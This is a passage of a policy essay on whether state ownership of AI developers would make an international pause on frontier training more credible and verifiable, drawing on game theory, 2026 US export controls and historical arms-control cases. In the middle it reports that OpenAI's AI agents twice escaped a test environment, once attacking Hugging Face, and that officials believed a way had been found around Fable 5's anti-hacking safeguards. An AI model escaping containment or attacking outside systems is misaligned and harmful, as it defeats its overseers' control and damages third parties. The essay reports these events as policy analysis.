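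Ownership also doesn't determine the number of projects. A government could own five developers and let them compete, or it could give a single private company a monopoly. The argument from prestige applies best to a government that buys its developers and merges them into a national project. It hardly applies to a fund that owns 5% of each company, since few people would see the fund as a national mission. Leaders could also take pride in a pause if they had negotiated it and could present it as their achievement.

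### Who would check the owner

State ownership gives a government a financial stake in the companies it would have to restrain, whereas a government enforcing a pause on private companies has no shares to protect. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without clear barriers between those roles.

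Kalash supports small public stakes and proposes rules to keep them harmless. A fund independent of any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI would hold the shares. It would have few or no votes, and the companies would get no protection from safety regulation. These rules would help with the conflict of interest and might keep the fund from doing much harm to a pause, but the government's stake would be passive and would do nothing to help one.

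Private companies can also act as a check on the government. When several developers compete, each has a commercial reason to expose wrongdoing at its rivals and staff with the technical knowledge to notice it. Forethought lists the loss of such staff among the dangers of a single project. Under a pause, they could report a competitor training in secret.

A private company can also refuse to take part in a breach. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands, and the government labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", as Huddleston and DeHaven recount. If a government that depended on private developers had signed a pause and secretly wanted to resume training, it would have to involve one of them, and that company could refuse, go to court or tell the press. At a state laboratory, the government could replace a director who objected. This check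 would often fail, since many developers would be glad to resume, but if the government owned all of them, there would be no independent company to refuse.

### A promise that the government can reverse

A government with full control over its AI developers may struggle to make credible promises about them. Economists have studied this problem in the history of public debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) tried to explain why lenders distrusted the English Crown for most of the seventeenth century and then, within a few years, lent it more than they ever had.

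"Constitutions and Commitment" (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that rulers can make promises credible either by building a record of keeping them or by accepting rules that prevent them from breaking their word. A good record is seldom enough. Rulers who expect to borrow again have a reason to repay, but when a war threatens their survival, they care much less about future loans and are more tempted to default.

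The Stuart kings raised most of their loans under threat and repaid them late. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 of that in December 1609. The Crown took 11 years to repay a forced loan of 1617. Lenders could do little about it, because the king could issue his own rules and a royal court, the Star Chamber, could in some cases reverse judgments against him. The Stuarts also dismissed two chief justices who had ruled against the Crown.

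After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Giving up the power to break its agreements made the Crown much more creditworthy, and government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

North and Weingast do not discuss treaties, but their reasoning applies well to a pause. Private developers stopped by statute cannot lawfully resume until the legislature changes the law, but a government that stopped its own laboratory by internal order can restart it with another. The ability to act without a new law, one of the main attractions of state ownership, would make a halt quicker to impose and quicker to abandon. North and Weingast found reputation least reliable when a state's survival was at stake, and a government that suspected its rival of secretly building superintelligence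 would probably believe its own survival was at stake.

Courts can limit a government's discretion even in an industry where the state owns companies. ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, describes an example from Norway's oil industry. In 1972 the government imposed new royalty terms and refused to exempt existing licence holders. Phillips Petroleum sued, and in 1985 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the state could not change existing licences unilaterally. The United Kingdom continued to revise its terms at will. Norway had a fully state-owned oil company throughout this period, but its courts could still overrule the government. A government that owned its AI developers could likewise put a halt into law and let courts enforce it, but it would then lose a supposed advantage of ownership, which is being able to halt development without passing a law.

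Legislatures and courts also protect a promise only if the people in them want the government to keep it. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, revised North and Weingast's argument, arguing that more veto points (bodies that can block a decision) can make a government's promises more credible, but that whether they do depends on the structure of partisan interests. The English Parliament represented wealthy people, who had an interest in secure property. Congress would protect a pause only if enough of its members wanted it to last, and a Congress eager to race might be the first to demand an end to it.

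### Both cases in one model

State ownership helps a pause if it prevents more involuntary defections than it causes deliberate breaches. A small game can illustrate how the two effects combine. Its payoffs and probabilities are invented, except where they come from a named work.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a race between the United States and China to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. Each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only out of fear that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think that racing would be dangerous even for the winner, because it could provoke a war between great powers or produce a system that nobody can control. If the winner did keep control, the few people in charge might have enough power to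 end democracy at home. A government that understood these dangers would not want to race against a rival that had stopped.

Suppose that a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| The government's choice | The other side halts | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other side complies with a pause. Halting is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Halting is the better choice when

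4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3.

The other side complies only if it avoids both kinds of breach. If the two risks are independent,

p = (1 − chance of involuntary defection) × (1 − chance of deliberate breach).

Private ownership might bring a high risk of involuntary defection and a low risk of deliberate breach. State ownership might reverse this, though the risk of deliberate breach would depend on how much the government wants to continue developing AI.

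| Who owns the other side's developers | Involuntary defection | Deliberate breach | Chance of compliance | Is halting worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | 30% | 10% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | No |
| The state, moderately tempted | 5% | 20% | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | Yes |
| The state, strongly tempted | 5% | 35% | 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 0.62 | No |

With these numbers, state ownership makes a deal possible as long as the chance of deliberate breach stays below about 30%. Above that, the government's temptation to breach cancels out the benefit of its better control. New laws could also make a deal possible without state ownership if they cut the risk of involuntary defection by private developers from 30% to 25%. Compliance would then rise to 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, which is just enough to reach the threshold.

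Ownership would also change what the owner wants for itself. Suppose that income and prestige add an amount b to the value of racing, whatever the other side does. Halting then pays for the owner only if

p > (2 + b)/3.

If b is 0.5, the owner has to be 83% sure that its rival will comply, up from 67%. If b is greater than 1, the owner prefers to race even against a rival that is certain to stop, and the trust dilemma becomes something like a prisoner's dilemma. A financial interest in AI can therefore damage a deal by making the owner both less trustworthy and less willing to rely on anyone else's promise.

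These results depend heavily on how bad a race would be. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10 and mutual racing a value of 1, with 2 for the side that races alone and 0 for the side that halts alone. (Their printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but their explanation requires this order.) Halting is then the better choice when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9. All three cases in the table easily meet this condition, whoever owns the developers. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even far from perfect verification could support an agreement. If governments come to see the race as they do, the dispute about ownership will matter much less. It matters most when governments think racing is bad enough to want an agreement but not bad enough to accept an unreliable partner.

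The model can't say which row of the table is closest to reality. That depends on four points on which the two cases disagree:

- The power to halt. Ownership may reduce involuntary defection as sharply as the table assumes, or a government may get nearly the same control over private developers through laws, licences and pressure.
- Verification. A government that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat, since its rival would resume training too. A state can open its own sites to foreign inspectors, but it can also use its control over staff and buildings to hide things from them.
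- Willingness. A government with a financial interest in AI may resist a halt more than one without. But private shareholders resist limits as well, and they can lobby a government that owns nothing.
- Rivals' belief. The p in the model is an estimate that officials in another capital make. A government that fully intends to keep its promise still gets no deal if its rival puts the chance at 60%.

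## Does ownership add to a government's power to stop training?

The third view of state ownership is that a pause depends on how much power a government has over its developers, and that owning them adds little to that power. For example, a government can ground an airline's planes or take a drug off the market without owning any of the airline or the drugmaker. If this view is right, the model above exaggerates the difference between private developers (a 30% risk of involuntary defection) and state-owned ones (5%), because good laws could remove most of it.

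### Control without shares

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* takes this view of both countries. It treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a wide range of controls, and argues that the important dispute is over who has the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

The essay predicts that the US government would escalate in stages. It would first demand information from AI companies through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then impose conditions, such as official access to training runs and a say over risky releases. Next, it would draw the companies into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity. It would seriously consider taking them over only if these steps failed or after a crisis. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional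 law that nobody could settle quickly, so the essay predicts that the companies will more likely come to resemble defence contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state.

China needs formal ownership even less. Beijing can already use security reviews, model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and administrative instructions. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to tighten these controls before it seizes any company, partly because a nationalised laboratory might lose its best researchers. The power to compel a company doesn't guarantee good research, but that matters much less for a pause, because the state wants the company to do less research.

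Passing a law against large training runs would be simpler than nationalising AI developers. A government frightened enough to want a pause might nationalise them despite lawsuits and compensation claims, but the same fear would also help it pass the law.

### What Washington stopped in June 2026

The Trump administration tested its power over private developers three times within a month.

The US government began with a voluntary scheme. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified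 test of their hacking ability. Under the final order, nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The scheme therefore delayed no release or training run, and it gives officials no legal basis to delay one.

Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either one. Fable 5 was the public version of Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, for selected users. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening.

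Officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

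The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls.

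The legal basis allowed quick action but was shaky. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explains. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

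Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found several problems with this legal basis. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still before Congress. It was also hard to justify a worldwide ban under a rule about particular countries. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended within weeks, which probably left the legal question open.

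In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI, without a formal order, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on June 26 and, after government testing, to the public on July 9, a delay of 13 days.

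OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. Anthropic had just lost two products overnight, which must have made the request harder to refuse. When OpenAI announced the model's public launch, a White House official denied having cleared it and said that "no such permission is required or granted", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

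Both companies quickly gave way to a government that owned none of their shares. This is good evidence for the third view when applied to releases, but weaker for a pause, because a president can hardly promise Beijing in a treaty to use a power that the White House says it doesn't have.

### From release to training

These measures restricted who could use existing models, and none of them stopped a training run. Export controls would be a poor tool for stopping training, since a company that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing. An order could slow the work by keeping foreign researchers away from it, but the remaining staff could continue.

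This difference matters because a pause that starts at release is too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer may be unable to prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to prevent the training itself, and bases his plan for this on the draft by Scher and colleagues. The plan doesn't depend on who owns the developers.

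It does depend on training remaining expensive. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The time until it takes only 10^24, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, would be

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years at the slowest rate, and

ln(100) ÷ ln(60) ≈ 1.1 years at the fastest.

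More and more organisations would be able to afford such a run. Buying today's leading developers would give a government no control over new ones, whereas a law could cover those from the day they started.

OpenAI has shown that stopping training is technically easy for whoever is in charge. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Under its new procedures, staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

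Agents escaped again in September despite the improvements, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In November, it described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job.

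No government seems to have ordered either pause. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and its competitors carried on. Anthropic said in August that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At least one private company can already stop a run in under a minute. A government that wants a pause needs the legal right to make every developer do so and to keep them from starting again.

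### Laws that reach private developers

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing such powers into law, but they mostly concern products. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand that the provider restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers but would struggle to stop anyone from training one.

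The Act does give the Commission some early warning, because a provider must notify it when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or when the provider knows that it will. That threshold is still ten times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what a pause needs, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures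 would take 18 months to start, and none of the three is law.

The third view is therefore right that a government could have the power to stop private training, but in the West that power is still mostly at the proposal stage.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has already ordered a private industry that runs on computing power to stop. Bitcoin miners compete for newly issued coins using specialised machines that consume a lot of electricity. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on mining, and within weeks several provinces had told mines to close and power companies to cut off their electricity.

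The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, publishes the best-known estimates of where mining takes place.

| Month | China's estimated share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

An industry is unlikely to have vanished completely and then regained more than a fifth of the world market in a single month. The Cambridge estimates come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. The participating pools represent less than half of the network, and the researchers assume that the rest is distributed in the same way. They locate miners by internet address, so a miner in Sichuan who connects through a server abroad is counted as foreign. The researchers suspected that many Chinese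 miners had hidden their location over the summer and had become less careful by September.

But most Chinese machines probably did stop for a while. The network's total computing power can be estimated from how quickly it adds blocks of transactions, without knowing where any of the machines are. It fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July, about as much as China had contributed. Some Chinese machines then started up again in secret, and others went abroad. The American share of mining rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled.

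Beijing thus stopped most of a private industry in about two months without buying it, but could not stop all of it or keep the machines in the country. A ban on frontier training should be easier to enforce in one respect, because a frontier run needs thousands of connected chips, while a miner can earn money with a few dozen machines in a shed. But the ban would have to be much stricter, because one hidden training run could defeat the purpose of a pause, whereas Beijing could tolerate Bitcoin mining that continued at a fifth of the world total.

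State ownership of China's cryptocurrency mines might have kept more machines from leaving the country, but it would not have guaranteed obedience. In November 2021, China's main planning agency announced another clean-up of the industry, and its stated targets included mining by state-owned organisations.

### Whether states control the firms they own

The political scientist William Norris studied this problem in *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), which asks when a state can get companies to serve its strategic aims. Norris names five conditions that affect state control:

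- how united the state is
- whether its goals are compatible with the companies' goals
- how the market is structured, including how many companies there are
- how directly the companies report to the state
- how resources are divided between the two sides.

Ownership mainly changes whom a company reports to. It can also bring the company's goals closer to the government's, but managers who are promoted for growth may still want to expand when the government wants them to stop. Ownership does little to unite a government whose ministries disagree, and officials may still depend on the company's own experts to tell them what it is doing. That dependence would be severe for frontier AI, because few people outside the developers understand their training runs well.

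State ownership did not prevent a Chinese company from supplying Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. In 1995 a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation, which the Chinese state owned outright, sold about 5,000 ring magnets for around $70,000 to the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's weapons. The magnets are used in the bearings of enrichment centrifuges. The laboratory was not under international inspection, and China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier.

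A Chinese state-owned company's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan became public in February 1996, and China faced possible sanctions under American law. Chinese leaders said they hadn't known about the sale. In May the Clinton administration decided against sanctions, saying it had no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors.

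If China's leaders were telling the truth, this was an involuntary defection by a wholly state-owned company in one of the most sensitive industries. If they weren't, it was a deliberate breach that they passed off as the company's mistake. Suspicion was reasonable, because China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme before. Either way, the case weakens the claim that state ownership leaves a government without excuses, since Beijing blamed the company and Washington accepted that explanation.

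A frontier training run would be much harder for an owner to overlook than a $70,000 magnet order, because it takes up a large data centre for weeks or months. Smaller violations are more like the magnet order. A team in a state laboratory could continue forbidden research, or train a 10^23 FLOP model on a few spare chips without asking for approval, and the minister responsible might never hear of it.

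### What ownership adds

In China, ownership would add very little to the government's power to stop training. The state can already give orders to the large developers, and most of the operators that escaped its cryptocurrency mining ban were ones it would not have bought.

Ownership could add more to the government's power in the United States, where no statute clearly allows the government to stop a training run. As a developer's owner, the government could cancel the run itself, much as some oil-producing states can tell their national companies to pump less. But buying a developer would also require legislation, and Congress could instead pass a law against large training runs, which would cost less and apply to every company.

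The model in the previous section shows how good that law would have to be. It gave a moderately tempted state owner a 76% chance of complying with a pause. If private developers remain in private hands and the risk of a deliberate breach stays at 10%, regulation does better than ownership when

(1 − chance of involuntary defection) × 0.90 > 0.76,

which means that the law has to bring the risk of involuntary defection below about 16%. That is roughly half of the 30% assumed for private developers without such a law. A clear statute with inspectors and heavy penalties could plausibly achieve this, whereas informal requests of the kind that delayed GPT-5.6 probably couldn't over several years.

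Ownership can let a government stop dangerous training that even a good law fails to cover. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, treats ownership as the right to make all the decisions about an asset that a contract hasn't already settled. This right matters most when the contract leaves important decisions open because nobody could foresee them. The paper isn't about AI, but its reasoning suggests that ownership is most useful against dangers that the rules failed to anticipate. For example, a law that caps training at 10^24 FLOP does not stop a developer who finds a way to make a dangerous model with less. Regulators would have to amend the rule and perhaps defend it in court, while a government that owned the developer could end the project the same day.

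An American law against certain kinds of AI research could face a challenge on free-speech grounds, especially if it stopped people from publishing. A government that owns the developer can instead assign its researchers to other work, as any employer can, although they remain free to resign.

A passive stake would bring none of these advantages, so a government that held one would need the same laws as a government with no shares.

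## Is a halt easier to verify when the state owns the developer?

A government that owns a developer could end a project in a day, but its rival would want proof that the declared data centres had stopped all banned training and that there were no undeclared ones. State ownership tends to help with declared sites, because an owner can let inspectors in, but it tends to make secret sites harder to find, because a state project has no outside investors to inform and can forbid its staff to talk. Secret sites are the bigger problem, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers them the most difficult challenge in checking a ban on AI research.

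### Checking the declared data centres

Inspectors would start by locating the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply to work out the farthest away it could be. The chip would sign the reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Counting by hand could begin immediately, while remote reporting probably needs chips with better protection against tampering.

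State ownership has mixed effects on chip tracking. A government that owns a developer can order a full inventory of its chips, though a law could require the same of private companies. But Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips and refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres. Chips can also pass between a state-owned laboratory and the armed forces without a sale, which leaves foreign investigators with fewer records to follow.

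Inspectors would have to check what the chips are being used for. A data centre could log every job, and inspectors could check the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. If the logged jobs account for nearly all available chip time, too little is left for a banned training run.

With a cap as low as the one that Scher and colleagues propose, "nearly all" has to be very close to all. At the earlier estimate of about 10^15 useful operations a second for an H100, a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach the cap in

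10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours. That is 0.3% of a year, so a log that left 1% of the chip time unexplained would leave room for three banned runs.

Physical limits on the network could make verification easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections would be fast enough for a model to answer users in text, but too slow for the groups to train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, so they would learn little about a company's trade secrets or a government's military systems. A single group of 128 H100s could still reach the cap in about 90 days, so an agreement with such a low cap would need smaller groups or further checks.

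Scher and Thiergart write that most of these tools need years of development. State ownership would therefore help most in the early years of an agreement, when inspectors would depend on getting into buildings.

A government can also station inspectors permanently at sites it doesn't own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and private utilities own most of those plants. But those inspectors work for the American government. Chinese inspectors would be much harder to accept in an American data centre, whoever owned it.

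### Finding undeclared ones

Satellites can photograph a new data centre whoever owns it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be incredibly difficult to keep secret because it would need so much construction. Electricity records can also point to a site, but a government can hide them by building on a military base and classifying the paperwork, while a private operator usually has to buy power from a utility and apply for permits. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use power data to tell training from other work if the operator wanted to deceive them. Satellites and power data would therefore be good for detecting a frontier-scale project, but they could easily miss a training run just above the cap.

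Inspectors could also interview researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, few enough to make interviews practical. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. A state employer can order its staff to attend, while employees of a private company might refuse. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. At a state laboratory, however, the state would employ both the supervisor and the researcher, who might speak less freely as a result.

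State ownership probably harms verification most by deterring whistleblowers. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects, and proposes rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee who reports a private company's secret training run helps the government enforce its own law, but one who reports a state laboratory's secret run exposes the government, perhaps to a foreign power, and could go to prison. Scher also suggests guaranteeing asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which an employee of a state laboratory might need.

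Intelligence services would look for secret AI projects by intercepting communications, following money and recruiting sources. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. Barnett points out that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. If they already worked for a state-owned developer, the government wouldn't need to hire them away from a private company, and their move to a secret project might be harder to detect.

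If a developer's models improve more than the permitted training can explain, outsiders have reason to investigate a possible breach. A company that broke the training cap would probably want to sell the resulting model, while a state could keep it for its own use. Scher acknowledges that testing models cannot work when development is entirely secret.

A ban on research would be harder to check than a cap on training. About half of the new algorithmic methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, according to work by Barnett that Scher cites. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including search warrants, sting operations and AI systems that read a laboratory's code and tell inspectors only whether it breaks the rules.

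The threat of prosecution would discourage many people from doing banned research. Scher roughly guesses that it would cut the effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its former level. But a government that secretly ordered the research would not prosecute the people doing it, so this deterrent is much weaker against a state project. Leaders could partly make up for this by telling officials to report violations even when a superior had ordered them. In 1973, CIA Director James Schlesinger similarly instructed his staff to report activities outside the agency's charter.

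### Why governments keep inspectors out

An honest government may still refuse an inspection. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but that access may also reveal information that would help their side in a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat if

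[q + d(1 − q)] × S ≥ qG − k.

Here q is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that monitors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of trying. G is what the cheater gains from success. S is the total benefit of a deal, and so the most the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is what a cheater should expect to lose, since the deal ends if the effort succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and monitors detect it. The right side is what the cheater should expect to gain.

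Suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and q is 10%. These numbers are made up. The inequality becomes

(0.1 + 0.9d) × 10 ≥ 4, which means d ≥ 0.33.

Monitoring has to catch at least a third of attempts. If the prize for cheating rises to 80, it has to catch two thirds.

The trade-off also limits how closely a site can be monitored. Suppose inspectors at a purely commercial data centre could catch up to 80% of cheating attempts without learning something its government could not risk revealing. At a site that also ran military systems, they might be able to catch only 50%. A deal would be possible at either site if cheating offered the smaller prize, but only at the commercial site if it offered the larger one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this limit a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could agree on closer monitoring.

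One comparison of two imaginary states partly addresses the question of ownership. In the first state, the press is free, and civilian firms with no security role own the sites that need inspecting. In the second, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspections would be riskier for the second state because they would expose other secrets. The two states differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ownership. A civilian state laboratory would fall somewhere between them.

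Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. A state AI laboratory that obeyed the cap could likewise look guilty if it kept inspectors away from its military work.

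Rivals sometimes agree to intensive verification. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states expecting deception may risk such an agreement when political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, makes the future uncertain.

### Would a state developer's work be classified?

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 study of 24 weapons technologies, examines how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is widely used.

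| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreement possible with little or no inspection |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Nuclear fuel production: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | Modern satellites, drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these combinations a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones unless inspectors can examine their inner workings, and governments will hesitate to reveal algorithms they also use elsewhere.

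Katzke and Futerman apply the same theory and accept that an agreement on AI in general would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about one on superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist. Governments could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping training chips separate from the chips that run military AI. They add that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to distinguish.

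A cap on training also avoids part of the problem that worries Vaynman and Volpe. If every run above the cap is illegal, an inspector doesn't need to know whether a model is for military or civilian use. The inspector still has to distinguish training from the everyday running of models, but that is easier. Inspections could still expose other secrets, and state ownership affects that risk.

A state-owned developer could be easy to inspect if it published its research and did no military work. But a national project to beat a rival would almost certainly be secret, and secrecy was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting government control. Private developers could also be hard to inspect. If the Cairo Review is right that Washington will draw them into classified work, their data centres will hold military secrets too.

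Calling a government project civilian may not convince other states. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle, as Vaynman and Volpe recount. NASA, a civilian agency, was building the shuttle. The Americans insisted that it would never be a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. The Americans had similar worries about Soviet satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space.

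### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union gave other countries good reason to distrust civilian labels. It joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but has no inspection system. From the mid-1970s it built Biopreparat, a huge state organisation that supposedly did civilian work. Nearly 50 institutes and factories, including Biopreparat's, worked on weapons under civilian covers alongside five military laboratories, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

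An early clue came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes government documents, says the outbreak made Western governments suspicious but the real cause stayed hidden. Those governments learned far more in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. According to The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik said that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty. A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992.

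The defections led to inspections, but these did not settle the matter. In January 1991, American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts denied any offensive work. At one site a scientist mentioned smallpox research, which superiors then denied. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military sites, and later to military ones. Some visits took place over the next two years, but the arrangement collapsed before any visit to Russia's military laboratories. Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist, later wrote that public testimony covered only the nominally civilian part of the programme, and that the larger, military part remained unknown to outsiders.

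Russia's president may not have been in full control of the programme. In January 1993 The Spectator (1993) reported some signs that the scientists were disobeying Boris Yeltsin's order, given nine months earlier, to stop. If so, a state-owned programme that had breached the agreement with one government's approval continued to breach it under the next, against the president's orders.

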